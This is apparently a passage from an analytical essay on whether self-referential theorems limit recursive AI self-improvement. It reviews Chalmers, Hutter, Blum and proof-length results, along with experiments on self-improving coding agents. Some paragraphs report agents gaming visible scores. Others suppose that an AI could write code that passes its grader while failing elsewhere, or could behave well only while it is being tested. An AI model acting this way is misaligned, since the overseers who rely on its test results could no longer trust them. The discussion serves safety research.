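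### Chalmers's premises, and where self-reference could enter

Chalmers argues from three premises: people will build AI of at least human level; if they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow; and if that exists, superintelligence will follow. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

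The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, but machine learning probably is, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The third premise relies on the proportionality thesis, which is the claim that design ability keeps pace with intelligence.

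Chalmers discusses five kinds of obstacle. Self-reference could in principle supply any of them.

| Obstacle | What it would mean | Closest self-referential argument |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in intelligence space | Humans are already near the top | Every predictor has a blind spot |
| Failure of takeoff | People cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves | A program can build nothing greater than itself |
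| Diminishing returns | Each gain is smaller than the last | Complexity grows only logarithmically along a chain |
| Lack of correlation | The ability that grows is not one that people care about | A test score can rise while true ability falls |
| Failure to use the ability | Systems could build better successors but do not | A system cannot prove its successor trustworthy |

Self-referential arguments for limits on intelligence have to refute a fairly modest premise. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for some type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. A method that fails in the worst case can still work for the systems designers build. For example, no test can recognise every better program, but designers need only one series of improvements that their tests can recognise.

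The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning may reach intelligence by a different route from the human one, so designers need not understand their own minds first.

Answering these objections does not establish the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers's positive evidence for it is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability, like the one between Turing and an average person, can decide whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. This shows that a small advantage can have a large effect once, but gives little indication of whether the next generation would gain as much again. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people or AI systems might choose not to build the next system,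 or might stop others from building it.

### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. If a score doubles every generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the logarithm's percentage gains shrink towards zero. Chalmers accepts this and requires a measure that roughly fits people's ordinary judgements of intelligence.

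Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1: an agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter designed, has the highest possible score. Taken at face value, this upper bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

Hutter illustrates the bound with games. In a world with only tic-tac-toe, agents would soon learn to play perfectly, and no amount of computing power would make them play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but the search would take far too long. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

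No program can compute AIXI, so real agents are in the same position as the chess programs. Every program scores below the maximum on Hutter's measure, and some other program scores higher. Here self-reference leaves room to improve on any program, as it did when Putnam concluded that there is no cleverest possible learning machine. But the remaining gains become very small as scores approach the maximum.

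Small gains near the top could still matter a great deal. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the project about once in 23,000 attempts. If that rate rises to 99.99 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, the agent will succeed about nine times in ten. Hutter similarly suggests that a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive in a society of nearly optimal ones, though he calls his own comparison with split-second sports results weak.

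Replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) removes the bound, turning 0.9 into 10 and 0.999 into 1,000. The new score tends to infinity as the original score approaches 1, even though the agents behave as before. We therefore learn little from a proof that intelligence is bounded or unbounded until someone shows that the scale tracks what agents can achieve. For chess, Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible.

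It would help more to know where humans are on the scale. Hutter doubts that they are near the top, but cannot rule it out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that an explosion might also level off significantly below the limits of intelligence itself, although discussions sometimes tacitly assume that it would end only at those limits.

Hutter also distinguishes intelligence from speed. If a simulated society and its surroundings both ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If only one member ran faster, it would have more time to think about each observation and would probably make better decisions, although the available information might limit the improvement. For people outside, speed could matter as much as intelligence. A researcher who was no cleverer but worked a thousand times faster would do a year's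 work in under nine hours.

### Tasks with no fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some tasks have no fastest program. His theorem holds for a speed-up of any size that a program can calculate. For example, there is a yes-or-no problem where, for every program that solves it, another solves it exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. If the old program takes a million steps on one of these inputs, the new one takes about 20. The theorem applies to the new program too, so the improvements never end.

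The proof uses a diagonal argument with time limits. All programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let b(0) = 1 and b(n + 1) = 2^b(n), so the values of b begin 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536. On input x, each program i from 0 to x gets b(x − i) steps. On input 4, for instance, program 0 gets 65,536 steps, program 1 gets 16 and program 4 gets 1.

We now define a function f. For each input x, we find the lowest-numbered program that answers within its budget on x and that f has not already contradicted on an earlier input. We set f(x) to the opposite of that program's answer, or to 0 if there is no such program.

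If program i computes f, it takes more than its budget of b(x − i) steps on all but finitely many inputs x. If it finished within budget on infinitely many inputs, f would differ from its output on at least one of them.

A program can compute f faster by storing a finite table of which of the first k programs ever give an answer that f contradicts, and on which inputs. It then only has to run the programs numbered k and above, whose budgets are at most b(x − k). If k is slightly larger than i, this takes exponentially less time than program i does.

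The table is difficult to write because no general method can tell when it is complete. A program that has exceeded its budget on every input so far may still stay within it on a later one. Although a faster program always exists, no program can find it in every case. Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the faster programs in such a sequence also get longer.

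The task is artificial, since its only purpose is to defeat fast programs. The next budget after 65,536 steps has nearly 20,000 digits. The new program is faster on all but finitely many inputs, but those exceptions might include every input anyone will ever use. Functions like Blum's are typical only in the same topological sense as Belot's badly calibrated sequences.

Some everyday tasks leave almost no room for improvement. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, a standard method, needs about 19 million. Blum's theorem therefore does not imply that a self-improving system would find better programs for the tasks it needs to perform.

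### Stronger systems and shorter proofs

In 1936 Gödel stated a similar result about proofs in Peano arithmetic and second-order arithmetic, a stronger system that can also reason about sets of numbers. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, some theorem of Peano arithmetic has a shortest proof of length n in second-order arithmetic but no proof of length g(n) or less in Peano arithmetic. Gödel measured length by the number of steps and gave no proof. According to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Andrzej Mostowski proved the result in 1952 for length in symbols. Buss gave the first public proof of Gödel's own version in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994), along with a second proof that avoids self-referential sentences.

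A simple example is the statement "Peano arithmetic cannot prove this statement in fewer than a googolplex symbols". (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If Peano arithmetic had such a short proof, it could also prove that the short proof exists. That would contradict the statement, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by checking every shorter string of symbols, but that proof is far too long to write out. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument from consistency becomes a short proof.

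The same axiom, which we can call C, is enough to show that no computable function limits the savings:

1. For any statement P, the stronger system has a short proof of "C or P", because C is an axiom.
2. Suppose a computable function limited how much longer the proof in Peano arithmetic could be. A program could then find out whether Peano arithmetic proves "C or P" by checking every proof up to that limit.
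3. Peano arithmetic proves "C or P" exactly when Peano arithmetic plus the negation of C proves P.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic plus the negation of C is consistent. No program can decide, for every P, whether a consistent system with this much arithmetic proves it. So there is no such function.

A speed-up is not necessarily an improvement. The same proof works if we add C's negation, which is false, because Peano arithmetic plus C is also consistent. A false axiom can therefore shorten some proofs as much as a true one.

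Some of the affected theorems are less contrived. Harvey Friedman found one about rooted trees, which are diagrams that branch out from a single point. According to the theorem, there is a number n such that in any sequence of n trees whose k-th tree has at most k + 10 points, some tree fits inside a later one. The theorem has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, but its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least as long as the number given by a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. A mathematician limited to Peano arithmetic could never write that proof down, so a stronger system can make a theorem provable in practice. Neither Friedman's example nor Gödel's theorem shows how often stronger systems help in this way in useful mathematics.

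A system also has to find its proofs. In a 1956 letter, Gödel asked von Neumann how long a machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. He wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

Gödel considered how long a machine must take to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n, and noted that generalising the proof of undecidability rules out very little. Buss has since proved that the time must grow at least in proportion to n, which is roughly the time it takes to write the proof down. His proof uses a formula stating that a given machine will not accept it within a certain number of steps. Whether a machine could come close to that speed depends on the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Buss argues that none could, but he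 bases this on how hard mathematics seems to be for people and machines, not on self-reference.

### Systems that add their own soundness

A system can prove a limited form of its own reliability with a fairly short proof. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it is consistent. But for any given n, it can prove that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. Buss reports that in the 1980s Pavel Pudlák found a way to do this without checking every short proof, using a proof whose length grows only in proportion to n. A machine that will never write a proof of more than a billion symbols does not need a guarantee that covers longer ones. However, this guarantee covers only consistency, which is weaker than soundness.

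A guarantee that covers every length requires adding a new axiom to the system. Each step up the sequence F₀ (Peano arithmetic), F₁, F₂ and so on adds axioms of this kind. An agent facing the Löbian obstacle could only move down this sequence. Anyone who already trusts Peano arithmetic has good reason to trust F₁, because its new axioms only express that trust. The sequence continues past the finite numbers. F_ω combines all the finite stages, F_ω₊₁ adds the soundness of F_ω, and so on through every ordinal that a program can describe.

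Turing proved that if a checkable condition holds for every whole number, the stages can be described so that stage ω + 1 proves that it does. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a statement of this form. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that, with a stronger soundness axiom, such systems can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

Goodstein's theorem shows how the two axioms differ. Peano arithmetic can prove, for each particular starting number, that the Goodstein sequence reaches zero. It can also prove that it has such a proof for every starting number, but it cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. Feferman's axiom, called uniform reflection, allows this step because it says that if the system proves something about each number, then it is true of all numbers. One use of the axiom is therefore enough to prove Goodstein's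 theorem. The weaker axioms, which cover one statement at a time, never prove it, however often one adds them.

This is a real gain from self-reference, but Turing's and Feferman's full results depend on a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a simple version. Suppose we describe a system as having the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, the axiom 0 = 1. If the conjecture is true, this is an odd description of Peano arithmetic. But the statement that the system described this way is consistent implies the conjecture, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom. Adding that statement therefore gives a very short proof of the conjecture, but nobody would have a reason to add it without already knowing that the conjecture is true.

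Turing's proof builds a similar condition into the description of stage ω and does not use the consistency statements added at earlier stages. Turing recognised this and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", in a passage that *On the hierarchy of natural theories* quotes. Feferman's proof is much harder but has the same circularity. Recognising that a path through the stages is legitimate is at least as hard as recognising that the statement proved at the end of it is true.

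A program can write down a path of Turing's kind for any statement of the right form, true or false. If the statement is false, the path leads to an inconsistent system, so an AI that followed such paths without knowing which statements were true could end up able to prove anything. The AI also can't rely on a single path to prove every true statement of Turing's kind because, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, the existence of such a path would contradict Gödel's theorem.

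Turing also considered measuring a theorem's depth by how many stages are needed to prove it. Feferman showed that every true statement of arithmetic appears before stage ω^(ω^(ω+1)), if one is free to choose the path. Pakhomov and colleagues calculate more exact limits. For example, ω + 1 stages are enough for any true statement of the form "for every a there is a b such that, for every c, a checkable condition holds". They regard such a limit as a negative result because it means the number of stages does not measure a statement's strength.

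On an ordinary path with no hidden conditions, the number of stages does reflect the strength of the systems, and adding each new axiom requires trusting the previous system. An AI could improve its mathematics this way. But the strength of a formal system is a poor measure of the ability to design AI, so this is not evidence for an intelligence explosion, just as Alexander's falling ranks are not evidence against one.

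### One program that is nearly optimal

Hutter's 2002 paper seems to point in the opposite direction from Blum's theorem. It describes a single program, M, that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best program that people could prove correct. M receives a precise specification of the problem and an input x, and divides its time between three processes:

- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, works through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program p meets the specification and never takes more than t(x) steps.
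- Another, also with 10 per cent, calculates these time limits for the actual input.
- The third, with 80 per cent, runs the program that has the lowest limit so far. It starts again from time to time, with twice as many steps, so that it can switch when a faster program turns up.

If p is any program with such a proof, M's running time is at most

5t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

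where c and d depend on p but not on x. Time limits are usually quick to calculate, so on very large inputs M takes at most about five times as long as p's limit. Nobody has to discover p first. For example, if there is an unknown method for multiplying tables of numbers that is far faster than the known ones, and it has the required proofs, M already matches its speed to within this factor on large enough tables. M can also be almost as short as the shortest program that provably solves the problem.

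M is consistent with Blum's speedup theorem because it uses only programs that its formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove correct. On Blum's function, programs with large enough lookup tables are exponentially faster than M, so that system cannot prove them correct.

Self-improvement could still produce an enormously better program for inputs that a real computer could handle, even though the fixed program M is already within a factor of five of anything a proof-based system could find. This is because the constant c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the proof takes 1,000 bits, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, so M would be useless on those inputs. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and suggests that cleverer ways of searching for proofs might reduce them. The theorem also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which probably include designing a more intelligent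 machine.

Gödel's second theorem also applies to M. M's proof system cannot prove that M is correct, because such a proof would also prove the system's own consistency. M would therefore never select a copy of itself, and a Gödel machine using the same proof system could not prove that M gives the right answers.

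## Where the views part, and what working systems show

Most people on both sides of this dispute accept the theorems. They disagree about what the theorems imply for a system that someone could build, and the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Does improvement need a proof or full self-knowledge, or is evidence enough?
- Does the argument cover the cases that arise in practice, or only a case that someone constructs to make a procedure fail?
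- Is the system closed to outside data, tools and checkers?
- Does the quantity that the argument limits govern useful ability?

Working systems now provide evidence on all four. They have improved themselves by testing, without proofs and with little self-knowledge. Some of their gains have slowed or stopped, but nobody has traced a slowdown to self-reference, and several ordinary causes could explain it.

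### The "bootstrap fallacy"

The dispute had an empirical side long before language models. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many AI researchers considered it a fallacy to expect a machine to improve itself without limit. They called this the bootstrap fallacy, and based their view on experience more than on theorems. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement as a topic for study, but fifty years later every self-improving program had stalled at a disappointingly low level.

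The best-known examples were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, from the 1970s and early 1980s. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts by following rules of thumb, and Eurisko could also revise the rules. Both seemed to work well at first, then stopped making progress. Hall compares them to genetic programming, which produces programs by variation and selection and reaches a similar limit because the search is so large. If each step of a program allows ten choices, there are 10¹⁰ possible programs of ten steps and 10²⁰ of twenty.

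Hall also gives reasons to doubt the dictum. Evolution faces the same growth in possibilities, yet it did not stall at single-celled life, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable as structures become more complex. The scientific community also has no obvious limit on what it can learn, even though every scientist does. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that it may take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which would make takeoff slower than many people imagine.

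Particular early programs stalled, but this is little evidence about programs of a different kind. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was so poorly developed. Programming has since become one of AI's strongest skills, and the recent self-improving systems depend on it.

### Whether improvement needs proof or full self-knowledge

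Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it, called the scaffold, that gives the model instructions and tools. The language model never changes, so the agent can rewrite only its scaffold. Each round works as follows:

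1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt a further 140.
4. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

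After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents, so the search would not have found it by keeping only immediate improvements. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

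The agents had no proof that any change would help, and their self-knowledge was partial. They could read their own code and test results, but nobody can explain most of the weights in the language model they relied on.

Later systems have made better use of the evidence. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a possible parent on the results of all its descendants as well as its own, because an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. If an agent and its descendants have together passed 30 tests and failed 10, the system draws a random number from a distribution with a mean of 31/42, or about 0.74. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. Draws vary widely when there are few results, so the system still tries some agents that, together with their descendants, have had little testing.

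*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent, before changing its code, compares its attempts at two tasks or compares its own attempt at a task with another agent's. The Mendel and Huxley systems started from the same agent and ran the same number of tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley system raised the score from 68.3 to 73.3 per cent, and the Mendel system raised it to 78.3. On Polyglot, the Huxley system raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent, and the Mendel system raised it to 93.2. The SWE-bench gap is only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues caution that their budget limited them to few repeat runs.

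Even a poor forecast of how a successor will perform can be useful. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, measured the effect of 96 trial edits to an agent and fitted a simple formula to the results. The formula predicts an edit's score from the parent agent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was only 0.18 to 0.34. In twelve runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a search that used the formula raised the average score on unseen Polyglot tasks from 57.4 to 65.2 per cent. The Huxley method reached 64.0 per cent with the same number of tests, and the difference between the two methods is well within the variation between runs.

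These results show that evidence can be enough for improvement, but they don't show how far improvement by testing can go. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a deliberately simple agent, so some of its gains came from rediscovering what human engineers already knew. Its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed, but fell short of the best closed-source ones.

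### Whether the argument covers the cases that arise

No automatic test can judge every possible program correctly, but a self-improving system has to judge only the programs it proposes. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which the system AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent. Each rewritten agent worked on a set of AI engineering tasks with a fixed budget. It could see one set of scores as it worked, but its grade came from data it never saw. It replaced the current version only if its grade was higher.

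Seven rewrites passed this test, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. That agent also wrote all the rewrites, so the run did not test whether the improved agent could improve itself.

Srikanth and colleagues report mundane problems. Some rewrites had bugs, and random variation in the grades meant that a lucky rewrite could replace a better version. This second problem grows with the number of attempts. Suppose that none of 99 rewrites changed anything, and that grades varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 99 would still appear better by about 0.025. However, luck is unlikely to explain all the gains, because the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks that were not used for selection.

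The agents did not learn to exploit the scoring either. One task's scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the system repaired the program. The researchers also tested the agents on a different kind of task, where an agent could raise the score it saw without making the software faster in real use. The first agent did this in 55 per cent of cases and the final one in 32 per cent.

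This evidence comes from one modest system. A more capable AI that studied its grader might deliberately write a program that does well in tests and badly elsewhere. That program need not be the self-referential one in the theorems, and it could do more damage.

### Whether the system is closed

Lu treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model, software repositories and test results as resources from outside the changing agent. Limits on sealed systems therefore do not apply to the agent by itself. They would apply to the combined system if someone put the language model, the tasks and a list of random numbers on one disk and repeated the run with no outside connection. By the logarithmic bound, 80 rounds could then add only six or seven bits of Kolmogorov complexity to that system, plus a constant. The agent's score could still rise as much as before, because the improvement came from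 making better use of what was already on the disk.

Training a language model on its own output is closer to a closed process, and the gains often stop early. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* attributes part of this to model collapse, in which a model's output becomes less varied with each generation of training. It treats collapse as separate from the problem of self-knowledge, because collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

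A simple example shows how variety disappears. Suppose each generation learns its word frequencies from 1,000 words written by the previous one. A word that appears once in every 500 words on average has about a 14 per cent chance of being missing from that sample. If it is missing, the generation learning from the sample will never use it, and no later generation can recover it without outside text.

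An outside check can help with a different problem, which is that a model trained on its own answers is also trained on its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of a set of problems correctly. If it trains on all its answers, 70 per cent of its training data will be wrong. If a checker keeps every correct answer and lets through only one wrong answer in ten, about 81 per cent of the remaining data will be correct. But if the checker accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, which can happen when a model grades its own work, the figure stays at 30 per cent. A checker also can't help with problems the model never solves, because there are no correct answers to keep.

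Asking several copies of a model to vote is a poor substitute for an outside check. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compared 30 sets of attempts at 55 programming tasks, all by agents that used Claude models. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks (42 per cent), while the average agent failed on 36 per cent. Voting would not have helped, because the agents tended to fail on the same tasks. A reliable set of tests could pick out a correct program whenever at least one agent had written one. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but the study did not test any.

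Proof checkers are the most reliable outside check. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, a small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. An AI could write a proof too long for anyone to read, and people could still rely on the result without trusting the AI.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues drafted their paper with substantial help from AI, and used Lean to guard against false derivations. They had conjectured that choosing the best of several agents' answers could sometimes achieve more than the best single agent. While using Lean, they found a counterexample in which two agents reach different answers of equal value.

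This arrangement also avoids part of the Löbian obstacle. If a successor supplies a Lean proof with each of its theorems, its designer can check each proof without first proving that the successor reasons correctly. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. The designer still has no guarantee about conclusions that come without a proof.

Gödel's second theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency, so people base their trust in it on its design and record. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement describes the world correctly. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that Lean verified their algebra but not their assumptions about real coding agents. For most changes to an AI system, nobody knows how to state "this version is better" in a form that Lean could check.

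### Whether the limited quantity governs useful ability

Every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is at the same level of computability, yet the best one solved two and a half times as many SWE-bench tasks as the first. Benchmark scores track useful ability more closely than computability level does, but they can mislead. Liu and colleagues tested agents that had improved on one benchmark, Polyglot, using some harder tasks from another, SWE-bench Pro. The original agent solved 16.7 per cent of these tasks and the Mendel agent solved 26.7 per cent. The Huxley agent solved only 13.3 per cent, although it too had improved greatly on Polyglot.

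An intelligence explosion depends most on the ability to make further improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself, which is reasonable when the task is programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a research paper. The original system had a median score of zero on that task. Their version, which can also rewrite its own procedure for making improvements, reached 0.71. The starting agent had also scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

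They next tested whether a better procedure for making improvements would help with a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The original procedure produced a median gain of zero in 50 rounds, while a procedure that had developed on other tasks produced a gain of 0.62. This is some of the best evidence that an AI system can get better at improving AI systems. The advantage shrank over a longer run in which both procedures could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the systems that started with the developed procedure scored 0.64 and those that started afresh scored 0.61, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

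Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison, which they call the ignition test. They had either an agent from the middle of their eight-day run or the human-designed agent write the rewrites. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent did about as well in this role as the human-designed one, but three runs were too few to show whether either was better.

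### What a plateau can show

Gains on any score with a maximum must eventually shrink, whatever produces them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observed such a decline when coding agents had four attempts at each task. For agents that used Claude Sonnet, the average gain per round, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But tasks an agent had already solved could not add to the average, and the remaining tasks were harder. The researchers also found that in 401 sessions in which programmers worked with AI, the amount of code changed usually fell as a session went on. It fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed. Such a decline therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to AI, let alone to self-reference.

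The unchanging language model is another likely cause. An earlier self-improving agent called SICA raised its score on some SWE-bench tasks from 17 to 53 per cent by rewriting its own code. But *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA did no better on difficult reasoning problems than its language model alone, and levelled off at about 76 per cent. The same agent rewrote itself in both cases, so self-reference alone cannot explain the difference. Better tools probably help more with editing software than with problems that depend mainly on the model's reasoning.

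If the language model limits an agent, a stronger model should raise the agent's score. When Liu and colleagues moved their best Polyglot scaffold from a small Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the score rose from 93.3 to 96.9 per cent. A system that could also train its own language model would not have this limit, though it might have others. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left that step for later because of its cost. Their SWE-bench run already took about two weeks, and they do not know whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

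Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these causes, but have not run it. They would keep the language model fixed, give the agent new abilities one at a time, and test whether each ability lets it solve tasks it previously could not solve in any number of attempts. If the plateau rises each time, the scaffold was part of the limit. A plateau that remained after researchers changed the model, the scaffold and the tasks would be better evidence for a deeper limit, but someone would still have to show that self-reference was the cause.

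### The questions applied to one argument

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that every attempt to verify a self-modifying AGI fails because any system expressive enough to be generally intelligent is too expressive for an algorithm to certify as safe. Gumbau Mezquita claims that the same obstacle remains if developers restrict the system to finite hardware, check it again after each change, ask other AIs to supervise it, or settle for practical tests.

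The main theorem concerns an update rule that turns the code of one version of a system into the code of the next. It assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and remains so after the update. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update changes its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour.

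**Does the argument cover the cases that arise?** Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can tell whether a version known to be safe will still be safe after the next update. The paper's example, in which a program is safe if it halts on every input, contradicts this. The updated program gives the old program's output on the input 0 and runs forever on every other input. It is therefore never safe, and anyone can predict this without examining the old program. No algorithm can decide whether the old program was safe, but Gumbau Mezquita's inference is about cases where that is already known.

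The paper also infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. A different update rule shows that this is wrong. Under this rule, the new program runs the old one on the inputs 0 and 1. If both runs stop with the same output, the new program outputs that number plus one, whatever its own input. Otherwise it runs for ever. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. For example, it turns a program that outputs its input, which is safe, into one that never halts. But if the first version always outputs 0, the second always outputs 1, the third always outputs 2, and so on. The behaviour changes with every version, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

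The paper's conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose the new program treats the old one's output on input 0 as the number of a third program, runs that program, and halts only if it does. Predicting whether the new program is safe would then solve the halting problem, even if the old one is known to be safe. So whether anyone can certify the next program depends on the update rule, and developers can choose a rule that makes certification possible. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a fixed set of permitted changes, but objects that the restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

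The argument about finite hardware has a similar gap. It uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. The paper grants that an exhaustive search can check any single finite system, though this may take impossibly long. Developers need to check only the system they are about to run, which may still be hard, so they do not need a method that works for every finite system.

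**Is the verifier denied useful information?** Another theorem concerns verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. Someone who knows those inputs in advance can build a system that behaves well on them and badly on all others. This assumes that the verifier cannot read the system's code. If the code outputs 0 whatever the input, a verifier who reads it knows what the program will do on infinitely many inputs. A verifier can also choose its tests at random after the program is complete. A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs would pass 500 such tests only about once in 150 attempts, though much rarer faults could still go undetected.

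The argument about supervision assumes that every supervisor must be a self-modifying AGI, which would need a supervisor of its own. This is unnecessary where proofs are available. In Lean, for example, a small program that never changes can check the work of a far more capable system. The paper discusses a similar scheme, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action. According to the paper, the checking can be fast, but the AI would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a real drawback, but the scheme still avoids an endless chain of supervisors.

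**Is evidence enough?** The theorems rule out certificates that are infallible for every system, but a system that improves by testing doesn't need such a certificate. Gumbau Mezquita states that the results don't imply self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

The argument limits how certain people can be about a system, but not the system's abilities. Certainty matters more for safety than for ability, because a single failure of a powerful system could be disastrous. The paper's warning about tests is therefore worth taking seriously, even though its general conclusions do not follow. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards, and developers who looked only at its test results would not find out until they had deployed it.

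## What a limit of this kind would mean for takeoff

If one of the self-referential arguments did apply to real AI, it might change how fast takeoff goes, or only how far. A ceiling on ability would have almost no effect on speed until AI came close to it, while a limit that made each improvement harder or slower would affect speed much earlier. The theorems do not specify how high the ceiling would be or how large the slowdown, and the people who measure and forecast the pace of AI research do not rely on them.

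### Where each argument would enter a model of growth

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A system's intelligence, I, grows at the rate

dI/dt = O / R,

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R, its "recalcitrance", is how strongly it resists improvement. Some of the effort comes from outside researchers and some from the system itself, so O = aI + b. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as in Good's argument.

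The self-referential arguments would enter such a model in different places.

| Argument | If sound, it would act as | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A program can build nothing greater than itself | A ceiling at the starting level | No takeoff through self-improvement |
| Every predictor has a blind spot | A ceiling on how well equals can predict each other | A lower end point |
| A mind cannot fully model itself | A cost that rises with the system's size | Slower |
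| A system cannot prove its successor trustworthy | A filter that rejects every change without a proof | Slower, or none, if designers insist on proof |
| A designer must outrank any successor it fully understands | A need for outside input or a second designer | Slower, if these take time to find |
| No automatic test can recognise every improvement | A filter that rejects some good changes or accepts some bad ones | Slower |

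Suppose each good change makes an AI 1 per cent more capable, so its ability doubles after about 70 changes. If the AI finds 70 good changes a year and its test accepts them all, its ability doubles every year. If the test rejects nine out of ten, growth is still exponential, but doubling takes ten years. Accepting bad changes can do more damage. If half of the accepted changes made the AI 1 per cent less capable, it would make no progress.

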